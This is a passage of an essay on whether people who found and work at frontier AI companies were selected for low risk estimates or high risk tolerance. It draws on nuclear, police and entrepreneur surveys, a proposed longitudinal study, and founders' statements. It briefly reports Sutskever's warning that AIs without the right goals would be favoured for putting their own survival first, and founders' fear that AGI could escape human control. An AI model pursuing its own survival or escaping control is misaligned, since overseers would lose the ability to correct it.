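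AI companies also employ safety researchers, who work to reduce the risks of a technology their employer promotes. In the nuclear survey, risk judgments among scientists in the same field varied with their employer. In the nanotechnology survey, developers and safety scientists judged the risks differently even though most of both groups worked in universities. If both patterns hold in AI, safety researchers at the companies should be more worried than their colleagues who develop models, but less worried than safety researchers who work elsewhere.

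## Separating selection from training, loyalty and knowledge

A single survey of people who already work with a hazard can't show whether they were calm before they applied or grew calmer on the job. In 1999 Sjöberg set out the main alternatives to self-selection, which lead to different predictions: accurate knowledge, socialization, a sense of control over the hazard, the demands of a professional role, and trust in the people in charge.

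| Explanation | Who should be calmer | What should change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Future entrants, even before training | Nothing about the job itself |
| Accurate knowledge | Anyone with the same training, whoever employs them | New evidence |
| Socialization | Long-serving staff more than new staff | New colleagues |
| Perceived control | People who operate the technology, more than those who sell it | Losing hands-on control |
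| Professional role | People whose job is to promote the technology | Moving to a regulator |
| Trust | Anyone who trusts the people in charge, inside the industry or outside | A cover-up |

Researchers can test the effect of knowledge on people who don't work in the industry. *University Student Perceptions Of The Current And Future Role Of Nuclear Energy* (Mahler and Barber, 2013) surveyed 6,330 University of Idaho students on the first and last days of an environmental science class. Their answers varied by major, and they viewed nuclear power more favorably after learning its pros and cons. Loyalty to an employer can hardly explain that change. But the students may have learned more about the benefits without changing their minds about the danger.

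A French project compared students with firefighters, most of whom had training in radiation protection but did not depend on the nuclear industry for a living. In *Comparative analysis of the perception of nuclear risk among two populations*, 68 percent of the students and 49 percent of the firefighters were afraid of the nuclear sector. This gap fits the knowledge explanation better than the loyalty one. But the firefighters were probably older, and because they also chose a dangerous job, they may be less easily frightened in general.

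Trust is harder to separate from selection. *The differences in perception of radiological risks* (2013), a Belgian thesis, found that people with more trust in the authorities saw less risk from radiation. If trusting people are also more likely to take jobs in the nuclear industry, selection works partly through trust. Comparing only equally trusting insiders and outsiders would then remove part of the selection effect.

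### Views before and at the start of a career

Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, who surveyed the Swedish plant workers, also published a study of 380 high school students in 1991. Students specializing in economics or technology were the least concerned about nuclear risks and had the most positive attitudes to nuclear power. The psychologists suggested that the industry would recruit its future experts from groups that already saw less risk in adolescence.

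This is good evidence that some differences come before expertise. Economics students presumably learn little about reactors, so technical knowledge can't easily explain why they were calm about nuclear power. But few of them become nuclear engineers, so the industry's likely recruits were not the only students with a relaxed view. Only a small share of technology students go on to work at nuclear plants, and the study did not establish whether those few were calmer than their classmates.

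Girls rated most of the risks higher than boys did. If the technology classes were mostly boys, part of the difference between specializations was due to sex. Family background could have a similar effect, because a child whose parent works at a nuclear plant may grow up both comfortable with reactors and drawn to engineering.

In both cases the industry would end up with unusually calm recruits, even if none of them chose the job because of what they thought about the risk. A survey at entry could show that recruits were calmer than other people, but not that their beliefs about risk had led them to join. To test the second premise of the argument about AI, that risk estimates and risk tolerance affect who enters, researchers would have to compare people with similar families, schooling and early exposure to the technology.

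A Belgian study, *The differences in perception of radiological risks* (Perko, Adam and Stassen, 2015), came closer to the moment of entry by including new nuclear employees. The researchers also interviewed people exposed to radiation in their nuclear jobs, and members of the public with and without experience of radiological risks. Both groups of nuclear workers thought medical X-rays were riskier than an accident at a nuclear installation. Members of the public without experience thought the accident was riskier, and the ratings of those with experience did not differ significantly between the two.

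New employees therefore ranked these two risks as experienced workers did, so acquiring that ranking doesn't take years on the job. They could still have learned it in a physics degree or in their first weeks of training. The ranking also doesn't show how dangerous they thought either hazard was, because two people can agree that X-rays are the greater risk even if only one of them is frightened of both.

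Perko and colleagues found that people with more experience of radiation saw less risk in it. Experience may reassure people, or those who remain worried may avoid radiation.

### Following the same people

In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues questioned English police trainees in their second week, before they had worked alongside operational officers, and again nine months later. By then they had carried out some police duties, including arrests.

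In their second week, the police trainees already valued conformity and power more, and independent thought less, than other Britons of the same ages. These differences were small, but all of them suited police work. Nine months later, the trainees' values had not moved further in that direction. This looks like selection with little socialization, but a small change could have been missed. Only 39 people took part both times, enough to reliably detect a moderate change but not a small one.

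Other careers show different patterns. One example of socialization without selection comes from research by Guimond, which Bardi and colleagues describe. Engineering students started with much the same attitudes toward punishing criminals as social science and art students, then became more punitive during their studies. Jackson and others found that less agreeable people were more likely to join the military, and that they became even less agreeable afterward.

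Bardi and colleagues argue that values are harder to change than attitudes because they are more abstract and more central to how people see themselves. If so, people may already have most of their risk tolerance when they join an AI developer, since it depends heavily on values such as how much they care about strangers. Their risk estimates are beliefs about the world and may change more easily at work. No one has tested this on AI staff, but it is a reason to measure risk tolerance and risk estimates separately.

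How much a person changes may also depend on how much of their life the job takes over. The police trainees mostly kept their homes and friends. Socialization was more evident in another of the group's studies, which followed people who had moved from Poland to Britain. An engineer who moves to San Francisco to join an AI company and spends most evenings with colleagues may be more like the migrants than the trainees.

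### Dividing a gap into its parts

If staff at AI companies put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent on average, and comparable people who never joined put it at 21 percent, the gap would be 11 percentage points.

If researchers had asked the same people five years earlier, before any of them chose a job, they might have found that those who would never join averaged 20 percent and the 100 who would join averaged 15 percent. Among those 100, the 20 who later left had averaged 23 percent and the 80 who stayed had averaged 13 percent. With these earlier answers, the researchers could divide the gap as follows.

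| Source of the gap | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Entrants were less worried before they joined | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| The more worried entrants left | 15 − 13 = 2 |
| Those who stayed became less worried | 13 − 10 = 3 |
| People who never joined became more worried | 21 − 20 = 1 |
| Total | 11 |

Slightly less than half of the gap was present at entry. The other six points developed afterward, but two of them came from departures, which are also a kind of selection. The people who stayed became only three points calmer, but a researcher who compared this year's new hires, who average 15 percent, with longer-serving staff, who average 10, might conclude that the work makes people five points calmer.

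Three points could also understate the effect of the job. Perhaps alarming news made the people who never joined more worried, and would have done the same to the staff if they had worked elsewhere. The staff would then have gone from 13 to 14 percent, and the job would account for four points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which may be wrong, since people drawn to AI companies might interpret the same news differently.

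Researchers would have to trace the causes of any gap in risk tolerance separately from those of any gap in optimism, because people could enter the field unusually willing to gamble and only later come to believe that the odds are good.

### The missing study of AI builders

No published study appears to have asked people for their risk estimates and risk tolerance before they chose whether to work in AI and then followed them over time, though several have done parts of this.

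*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) analyzed answers from 273 students. The 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely than the rest to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Swedish technology students showed the reverse pattern. The Harvard students who had taken a class were also more likely to expect AI to surpass humans within 30 years. This fits the idea that people must take advanced AI seriously before they can fear it. Men also agreed more often than women that extinction risk should be a priority, but that difference could be due to chance.

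The class may have made students more concerned, or it may have attracted students who already were. The survey asked about career plans, but the answers were anonymous, so researchers can't match them to the jobs students later took. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) has a similar limitation because it compared students in AI-focused programs with others only once, after they had enrolled.

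*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the same 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The audience had chosen to attend and was already unusually worried, but the result suggests that risk estimates can move by several points quickly. Researchers who first surveyed an AI company's new employees in their second week, the timing used in the police study, could mistake the effects of introductory talks for selection.

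The closest thing to a long-running study is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records. Sarma and colleagues note that asking the same panelists repeatedly lets researchers track how individuals change their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth round was the first to repeat a question from the opening round in 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The experts had already chosen their careers when they joined the panel, but if some later move into or out of AI companies, their earlier answers would show what they thought before the move.

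A study designed to separate selection from training, loyalty and knowledge would start with students who have not yet specialized. Researchers would record the students' family background and previous contact with AI, then ask how risky they think AI is, how much risk they tolerate and what effect they expect their own work to have. They would repeat these questions when people apply for jobs, when they receive an offer or a rejection, and every year or so afterward, including after they leave a job.

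| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Applicants and similar students who never apply | Who is drawn to AI companies |
| Applicants who receive offers and applicants who don't | The companies' choices |
| People who accept offers and people who decline | The candidates' choices |
| New employees and narrowly rejected applicants, over time | The effect of the job |
| Employees who stay and employees who leave | Who drops out |

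Narrowly rejected applicants are especially useful for comparison because they wanted the same job and were almost as qualified. If their estimates stay the same while new employees' estimates fall, the job is the likely cause. Some will join a rival AI company, and the researchers would have to count them as entrants there. The researchers would also need to ask people who decline offers why they did so, since many will have done it because of the salary or location.

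An independent group would have to run the study and keep the answers from employers. Otherwise, applicants might give the estimate they thought the company wanted. Even with that protection, students who hope to work at an AI company may adopt its views years before they apply, so the first questions need to come early.

Starting the study early requires a large sample. Suppose one in 200 computer science students eventually joins a frontier AI company, and individual risk estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference at entry, researchers would need about 125 entrants, and so about 25,000 students. They would need roughly twice as many to measure later changes if participants dropped out at the same rate as in the police study, where fewer than half of the original 81 trainees took part both times.

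Starting with job applicants would be much cheaper, but it would miss anyone who had already ruled out AI companies because of the danger. A practical compromise would be to give many students a very short questionnaire and then hold longer interviews with those who apply. Neither design would include more than a handful of future founders, so researchers would have to study founders through what they wrote or said before starting a company.

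## Risk tolerance in career choice and among AI builders

The simplest way to measure risk tolerance among people who enter AI development is to ask them. In *Individual risk attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) analyzed how about 22,000 adults in Germany answered what they call the general risk question. Respondents rated whether they were "generally a person who is fully prepared to take risks" or tried to avoid them, on a scale from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing). The most common answer was 5, and about 7 percent chose 0. Men, younger people and taller people were more willing to take risks.

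The question mentions no stakes or probabilities, so a high answer could come from someone who enjoys danger or from someone who thinks most things are safer than people say. To check that it measures more than beliefs, the researchers asked another 450 people the same question and later had them choose between a sure sum of money and a 50% chance of winning 300 euros. The sure sum rose from 0 to 190 euros in steps of 10, and participants had a one in seven chance of being paid for one of their choices. Everyone knew the odds, so different beliefs about them couldn't explain the results.

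About 78 percent of participants were risk-averse, meaning that they accepted a sure sum smaller than the gamble's average payout of 150 euros. Those who had given higher answers to the general question required larger sums to give up the gamble. Answers to that question therefore reflect a real taste for risk, though they may also reflect beliefs.

People's willingness to take risks varies from one part of life to another. The German survey also measured it for driving, money, sports and leisure, health and career, and the correlation between any two of these was typically about 0.5, so willingness to take risks in one area accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in another. Willingness to take health risks was the best predictor of smoking, but smoking had little or no connection with willingness to take risks with money or in sports. This weakens the suggestion that fishing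 captains who smoke have a general taste for risk.

### Uncertain pay and dangerous work

Economists have long expected people who tolerate risk to end up in riskier jobs. *Cross-sectional Earnings Risk and Occupational Sorting* (Bonin, Dohmen and colleagues, 2006) tested this with the same German survey. It measured how much pay varied among workers in each occupation after accounting for education, experience and similar factors. Where this remaining variation is large, newcomers face more risk because they can't know whether they will be among the well-paid. Workers who were more willing to take risks tended to be in these occupations. The main analysis covered men in full-time jobs, but the pattern also held for women, in different regions and at different levels of experience.

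Years in a job with unpredictable pay might also make people more comfortable with risk. Dohmen and colleagues cite later research by Caliendo and others in which willingness to take risks raised the chance that someone would go on to become an entrepreneur. That order of events fits selection better than socialization.

The effect is noticeable but not large, and many cautious people still start businesses. In the German survey, people whose willingness to take career risks was one standard deviation higher were 43 percent more likely to be self-employed. If 10 percent of people with average willingness work for themselves, about 14 percent of the bolder group do. By a rough calculation, an effect of this size would mean the self-employed are a little over one point more willing to take career risks, on the 0-to-10 scale, than similar people in general.

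The evidence on physical danger is less direct. Bonin and colleagues cite a 2004 study by DeLeire and Levy, who found that people who are mainly responsible for a family's care tend to work in occupations with a lower risk of death. DeLeire and Levy used family role as a proxy for willingness to take risks. But a parent who loves danger might still choose a safe job for the children's sake. In the founder's model, the greater loss lowers this parent's threshold regardless of temperament.

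Start-ups are a closer comparison for AI companies. In *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019) analyzed answers from 999 people who worked in shared offices in the Boston area and St. Louis. They measured risk attitudes with two self-ratings and a real choice between a $5 gift card and a lottery for a $2,000 one. The table compares each group with employees who had never filed a patent.

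| Role | Extra risk tolerance, across the three measures |
|---|---|
| Founders | 22–41% |
| Chief executives and other leaders who were not founders | 13–24% |
| Employees who had filed a patent | 5–16% |

The employees with patents are probably the most like AI researchers, and they differed least from other employees. If AI companies follow the same pattern, selection for a taste for risk is strongest among founders and fairly weak among technical staff.

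These figures come from a single survey, and Kerr and colleagues caution that founding a company may itself make people more tolerant of risk. Founders may also describe themselves as bold because people expect it of them. Their lead over other company leaders was smallest in the lottery, the only measure that didn't rely on self-description. But the lottery was limited by its low stakes. A ticket was worth about $2 on average, yet 59 percent of people who rated their enjoyment of risk at 7 or lower chose it over the $5 card, compared with 71 percent of those who rated it higher. A review by Kerr, Kerr and Xu of research on entrepreneurs since 2000 found common results but also many disagreements.

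Joining a frontier AI company is also less financially risky than it used to be. Someone who joined Anthropic in its first year might have ended up with worthless shares. A researcher who joins in 2026 gets a high salary from a famous employer and could easily find another job. Selection for willingness to risk one's income should therefore have been strongest among the earliest employees, many of whom now hold senior positions.

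### A daily poll of Americans

Risk-tolerant members of the public are more likely to support AI development. For *Support for AI Development* (2026), the sociologist Jason Jones has asked 11 Americans a day since April 2024 whether they support further AI development, along with the general risk question. By the end of May 2026 he had 8,551 responses. Each extra point of risk willingness went with 0.203 points more support, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). People at 10 on the risk question would be about two points more supportive than people at 0, roughly the distance from neutral to "agree."

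The link lasted throughout the period, even though average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Men supported AI more than women did, and in Germany men were also more willing to take risks. But if the difference in willingness to take risks is about as large in the United States, it's too small to explain much of the link.

This is weak evidence about AI builders. Jones did not ask people how dangerous they thought AI was, so the bolder respondents may have supported it because they thought the risk was low. Respondents also may not have had a catastrophe in mind, since many who explained their answers wrote about jobs, everyday usefulness or companionship, and a growing share mentioned water or electricity.

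Agreeing with a statement in a two-minute survey also takes little effort, while building AI takes years and rare skills. Even if bold people in the general public like AI more, boldness might not distinguish the machine learning engineers who join a frontier company from equally skilled ones who refuse. Nearly all of those engineers may support AI in some form and disagree mainly about superintelligence.

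### Risks to other people

Bonin and colleagues regard the sorting of workers by risk tolerance as good for the economy, because most of the uncertain pay goes to the people who mind it least. But that benefit depends on the workers bearing the risk themselves. One of the paper's examples is fund managers, whose unpredictable pay should attract people who like risk. Those people then decide how much risk to take with their clients' savings. Similarly, people who join AI companies because they don't mind risking their income could end up making decisions about everyone's safety.

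The fund manager example is a prediction, and it assumes that people who gamble with their own money are also willing to gamble with other people's. That assumption may not hold, because even among risks to oneself, boldness in one area only moderately predicts boldness in another. None of the German questions were about exposing other people to danger.

A recent example from AI is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he wasn't risking poverty, but he gave up a large personal reward because he objected to a risk to everyone. He might have scored high on the general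 risk question for walking away from the money, even though he was refusing to take the risk of building frontier AI.

A founder who treats everyone else's life as equal to their own can still accept too much risk on other people's behalf, because success might bring the founder enormous wealth and a place in history. Suppose a catastrophe would be four times as bad for the founder as success would be good. The founder would then accept up to a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If most people would lose just as much in a catastrophe but gain only a tenth as much from success, they would accept only about a 2.4 percent chance. A founder who reasons "I would take this bet myself" could therefore impose about eight times the risk that most people would accept. But someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could reasonably accept more risk than a healthy founder.

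In other dangerous industries, the builders don't set the limit on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace today's limits for safety-critical systems to the first risk analyses of the Cold War, such as those for nuclear systems. They note that governments have not yet agreed on limits for AI, and argue that the public should deliberate about how much harm is acceptable. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thinks private companies should not be making this decision alone. Without an agreed limit, the risk everyone faces depends heavily on how much risk a few company leaders will tolerate.

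### Asking for the estimate and the limit separately

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 US national security practitioners, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Most had worked in government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. They also said what level of catastrophic risk would be acceptable in exchange for the wealth and power that leading the world in AI could bring.

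Twenty-six percent of respondents put the likelihood of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more. About 35 percent would accept only a risk of less than 1 percent, while 26 percent would accept 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept at least 20 percent. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit. Many thoughtful people may not have the fixed threshold that the founder's model assumes.

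Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. The table compares each person's estimate with their own limit.

| Estimate compared with limit | Share | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| Lower | 39% | 22 |

The think tank's headline finding is that 61 percent put the risk at or above the level they would accept. That total includes nine people whose two answers fell in the same range. Someone who estimates the risk at 2 percent and would accept 4 might be one of them, so only the other 45 percent clearly think the risk is too high. With so few respondents, that figure could easily be off by 13 percentage points even with random sampling. The researchers instead recruited through professional networks, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute,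 which hosts a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

The two answers also don't show what each person would do. The estimate covers catastrophes from AI anywhere in the world, while the limit concerns the pursuit of American leadership. Someone who expects a 10 percent risk and would accept only 5 percent might still want the United States to lead if they think the risk would be 15 percent if China led. A high limit might likewise reflect fear of a rival more than tolerance for risk.

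The answers also depended heavily on the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but most respondents put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1 percent. (The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), mistakenly presents the 33 percent as the share of respondents who expect AI to operate outside human control.) Comparing an AI builder's risk estimate with their limit would therefore be of little use unless both referred to the same event.

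Despite these problems, the survey is useful because it asked people for both their estimate of the risk and the most risk they would accept, which surveys of AI experts rarely do. The 22 people whose estimates were below their limits would have been hard to identify from estimates alone. Some may have thought the risk was tiny, and others may have thought it was substantial but worth taking.

### Builders who state high odds

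The best-known builders have given only one of the two numbers, their estimate of the risk. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly," and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20 percent, Axios reports. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade.

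These figures describe different events over different periods, but none is low by ordinary standards. Someone who expects a one in ten chance of extinction has not dismissed the danger, though Yudkowsky and Soares would call all these estimates far too low. Axios also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the most prominent people warning about AI, puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Builders and critics can evidently agree about the odds and still disagree about what to do.

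**They may accept the gamble.** In the founder's model, someone who puts the risk at 25 percent goes ahead only if they think a catastrophe would be at most three times as bad as success would be good. At 20 percent the ratio is four, and at 10 percent it is nine. Many people would find these ratios shockingly low for human extinction. But you can infer someone's tolerance from them only if that person thinks the whole risk depends on their decision, and hardly anyone at a large company thinks that. Amodei, Musk and Hubinger also didn't say, when they gave their public estimates, what level of risk would make them stop.

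**AI builders may think someone else would build it anyway.** In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, also said that AI developers continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

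If this is what builders believe, we can infer very little about their risk tolerance from their risk estimates. Suppose a chief executive expects a 25 percent risk if the company carries on. If they think the risk would be 24 percent without the company, they need to tolerate only one extra percentage point. If they think it would be 27 percent, carrying on lowers the risk in their view and requires no tolerance. Only if they think the danger would disappear when the company stopped must they accept the full 25 percent.

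Selection would then favor people with a low opinion of their competitors, even if they were not unusually optimistic about AI. That opinion can also be biased. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. A researcher who joins a company because its rivals seem reckless is also likely to hear about those rivals mainly from colleagues who agree.

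The calls for a slowdown from Amodei, Altman and many lab employees fit this explanation, since people who continue only because of rivals should welcome limits that bind everyone. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favored both a voluntary slowdown and binding rules for all AI companies. But on August 28 OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A company that feels forced to compete would do this while waiting for rules, but so would one whose leaders were comfortable with the risk. Support for a limit is more convincing from a company that would lose its lead by accepting it.

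People who stay at AI companies may think their presence reduces the danger. This is most plausible for Hubinger and Marks, whose job is to make AI safer. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage of development in which a model acquires most of its abilities. He and Hubinger could have made opposite choices even with the same risk estimate and risk tolerance, because Hubinger could more easily expect his own work to lower the risk. Their disagreement therefore isn't good evidence that those who stay are more tolerant of risk than those who leave.

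Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to." That makes it harder to argue that the company's work is safe, but he can still think the world is better off with him there. A safety researcher only needs to believe that their employer will go ahead with or without them. Amodei and Musk run their companies, so to claim that they reduce the danger, they must also believe that rivals would continue building superintelligence if they stopped, because otherwise stopping would be the safest thing either could do.

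Leaders who publicly give a high estimate of AI risk may still be optimistic about their own company. A leader might put the overall risk at 25 percent but think it would be only 5 percent if their company won the race. The lower estimate would then lead them to build, but an interviewer who asked only about AI in general would hear only the higher one.

### Which explanation fits best

Builders' public statements mostly support the explanations about rivals and about helping. But builders have a motive to prefer those reasons, because "a worse company would do it" is much easier to say than "I think this is worth a one in five chance of killing you." Their statements are therefore better evidence of their risk estimates, which are embarrassing to admit, than of why they stay.

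Different companies may also attract or produce different kinds of people. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," in contrast to Anthropic's. If he is right, many people at OpenAI may be there because they rarely think about the danger, while many at Anthropic have thought about it and continue anyway. This is one former employee's impression, and he spent only a few months at Anthropic.

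Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most optimistic people reach senior positions. It fits selection for risk tolerance better, since the most worried entrants in the 200-candidate example were also the most risk-tolerant. But senior staff may be more concerned because they know more, or because they joined when the company was small and hired mainly people who worried about AI.

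Interviewers could help to separate these explanations by also asking chief executives what level of risk would make them stop if every rival had verifiably stopped. One who would stop at 1 percent is continuing mainly because of competitors, while one who would carry on at 25 percent has a high tolerance for risk, whatever they say about the race. The interviewer would also have to ask how much risk they think their own company's systems pose, since someone who would stop at 1 percent but puts that risk at half a percent would carry on even if rivals had stopped.

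## Who founds a frontier AI company

Several founders of frontier AI companies were more worried about AI before they began than most of their contemporaries were. The simplest form of the selection argument predicts that they would have been unusually calm, since selection should be strongest among founders, who choose freely and have the most reason to feel responsible for what follows.

The main evidence is what the founders wrote and said, and its reliability varies. Founding announcements are partly job advertisements. Three days before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Elon Musk told Sam Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent," according to *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a compilation of emails that mostly became public through Musk's lawsuit. Private emails are usually franker than announcements, but many of these went to Musk from people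 who wanted his money, and both sides in the lawsuit had reason to publish whatever helped them.

### DeepMind and the single team

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. A year later, Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He used to bring up AGI and its dangers to see how people reacted, and he told TIME that many found the subject "completely bonkers." He also doubted that anyone could make AGI safe before understanding how it would work, which is a better reason to study AGI than to build it.

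Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by having a small group of elite scientists develop safe superintelligence at a secluded research center, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. With no rivals, the team could slow down whenever the work became dangerous, but the plan required everyone else with talent and money to leave the job to them.

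Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, tried to buy it in early 2014. DeepMind sold to Google instead, mainly because Google could promise enough computing power. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman later attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, listened to its plans and then backed a competitor. Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him.

### OpenAI as the alternative to Google

The competitor was OpenAI. Earlier in 2015, Altman had called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in two essays, reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. He wrote that surviving it might not be possible and that a good outcome was not the default. He wanted governments to monitor AI companies and require safeguards. In June, he told an audience that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies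 in the meantime (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*).

By then he had proposed one to Musk. In an email on May 25, he wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He didn't explain why a new lab would be safer. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the safest future was probably one in which many people had access to the technology. He also suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the lab was under way.

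Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist," meaning someone who favors humans over digital life, during an argument (Fortune, 2026). Musk had concluded that Page wasn't taking the danger of AI seriously. He was suing OpenAI when he testified, which gave him a reason to present his motives well, and accounts differ on whether the argument happened in 2013 or 2015. But his emails from the time are consistent with the story. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy."

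Much of this fear was about who would control AGI. In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship," whether under Hassabis or Musk. OpenAI (2024) says in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that he had demanded majority ownership and absolute control. OpenAI's founders also expressed the fear that nobody would be able to control AGI, which is a reason not to build it at all. But the fear that the wrong person would control it is a reason to build it first, and this fear did more to persuade them to start.

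OpenAI's founders also heard that their plan might backfire. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that making AI freely available could increase the danger, and pointed him to Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). *Should AI Be Open?* compares the idea to sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb that goes off if built wrongly. Sutskever replied within the hour that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to AGI, and Musk answered "Yup." Their replies addressed the objection to openness, but nobody in the exchange discussed whether a new competitor would speed up the race.

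Altman proposed bylaws requiring the lab to get its board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity. The Verge describes a further proposal for a "second key" to dangerous releases. Both proposals suggest that the people behind them thought the technology could be dangerous.

### Three companies founded by OpenAI's own people

Dario Amodei was skeptical about some AI risk arguments ten years before he co-founded Anthropic. In a paraphrased transcript of a phone call (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave a double-digit percent chance that everyone would die in an AGI disaster, and compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei, also on the call, thought this assumed too much. He said there might be no bomb, or trying to defuse it might set it off. By 2015, he was the person Sam Altman thanked most for reading drafts of Altman's essays on why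 people should fear AI, so his concern seems to have grown before he had a company to defend.

Anthropic's founding team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company expected AI to have an enormous impact but was not "confident it will go well." It treats a wide range of outcomes as plausible, from very little chance of catastrophe to a safety problem that nobody can solve. Its main reasons for working on the most capable models are that the worst problems may appear only in AI that is close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic admits that such research might also speed up dangerous technology. The essay appeared about two years after the company was founded, so it may make the reasoning behind the original decision look clearer than it was.

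Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in March 2023. In a June 2025 statement quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares, he said he had dragged his feet until he realized that AI was "happening whether I do it or not," and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought the result would most likely be good, and if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Of the founders' statements, this one best fits the simple selection argument because it combines optimism with acceptance of the risk.

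Sutskever helped in a failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They called safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time" (Fortune, 2024). They planned to advance AI's abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever announces new startup to tackle safe superintelligence*. ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* reports that they also promised commercial pressure would not affect the work, an implied criticism of companies with products to sell. The announcement didn't estimate the danger, but Sutskever had said in an earlier interview that unless people gave the first AGIs the right goals, natural selection would favor systems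 that put their own survival first.

### Comparative optimism

Apart from Musk at xAI, whose stated reason was mostly that AI was coming anyway, these founders believed AI would be safer in their hands than in someone else's. This is comparative optimism, the belief that a catastrophe is less likely if one's own company builds AGI than if a rival does. Tan's saviour premium is based on this belief, which a founder can hold while still thinking the overall risk is high.

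Suppose five companies are equally likely to build AGI first. Each founder believes that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if their own company gets there first and 30 percent if any of the others does. Each founder's overall risk estimate is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%

All five are very worried. Each also thinks the risk would be 30 percent without their company, so each believes that founding it lowered the risk by four percentage points.

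The five founders can't all be right that their own company is safer than its rivals. If every company carries the 30 percent risk that the founders attribute to their rivals, none of them has made anything safer. If the risk is instead the 10 percent that each founder estimates for their own company, the reckless rivals they set out to beat never existed. The companies might also really differ, with risks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. The overall risk would then be 30 percent, compared with 25 percent without the most dangerous company, so its founder would have raised the risk while sincerely believing that they had lowered it.

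The founders may disagree about what makes a company safe. Hassabis wanted one careful team, Altman and Musk wanted to spread the technology widely, and Sutskever wanted to keep away from the market. The companies can't all be the least likely to cause a catastrophe, even though each could be the safest by its founder's own standard.

Selection tends to inflate comparative optimism, just as it inflates people's confidence in their chosen projects in Van den Steen's model. Trout expects the winner's curse to be common in AI because it is a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. Outsiders therefore have more reason to discount a founder's claim that their own company is the exception than any other reassurance.

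### The case for a careful builder

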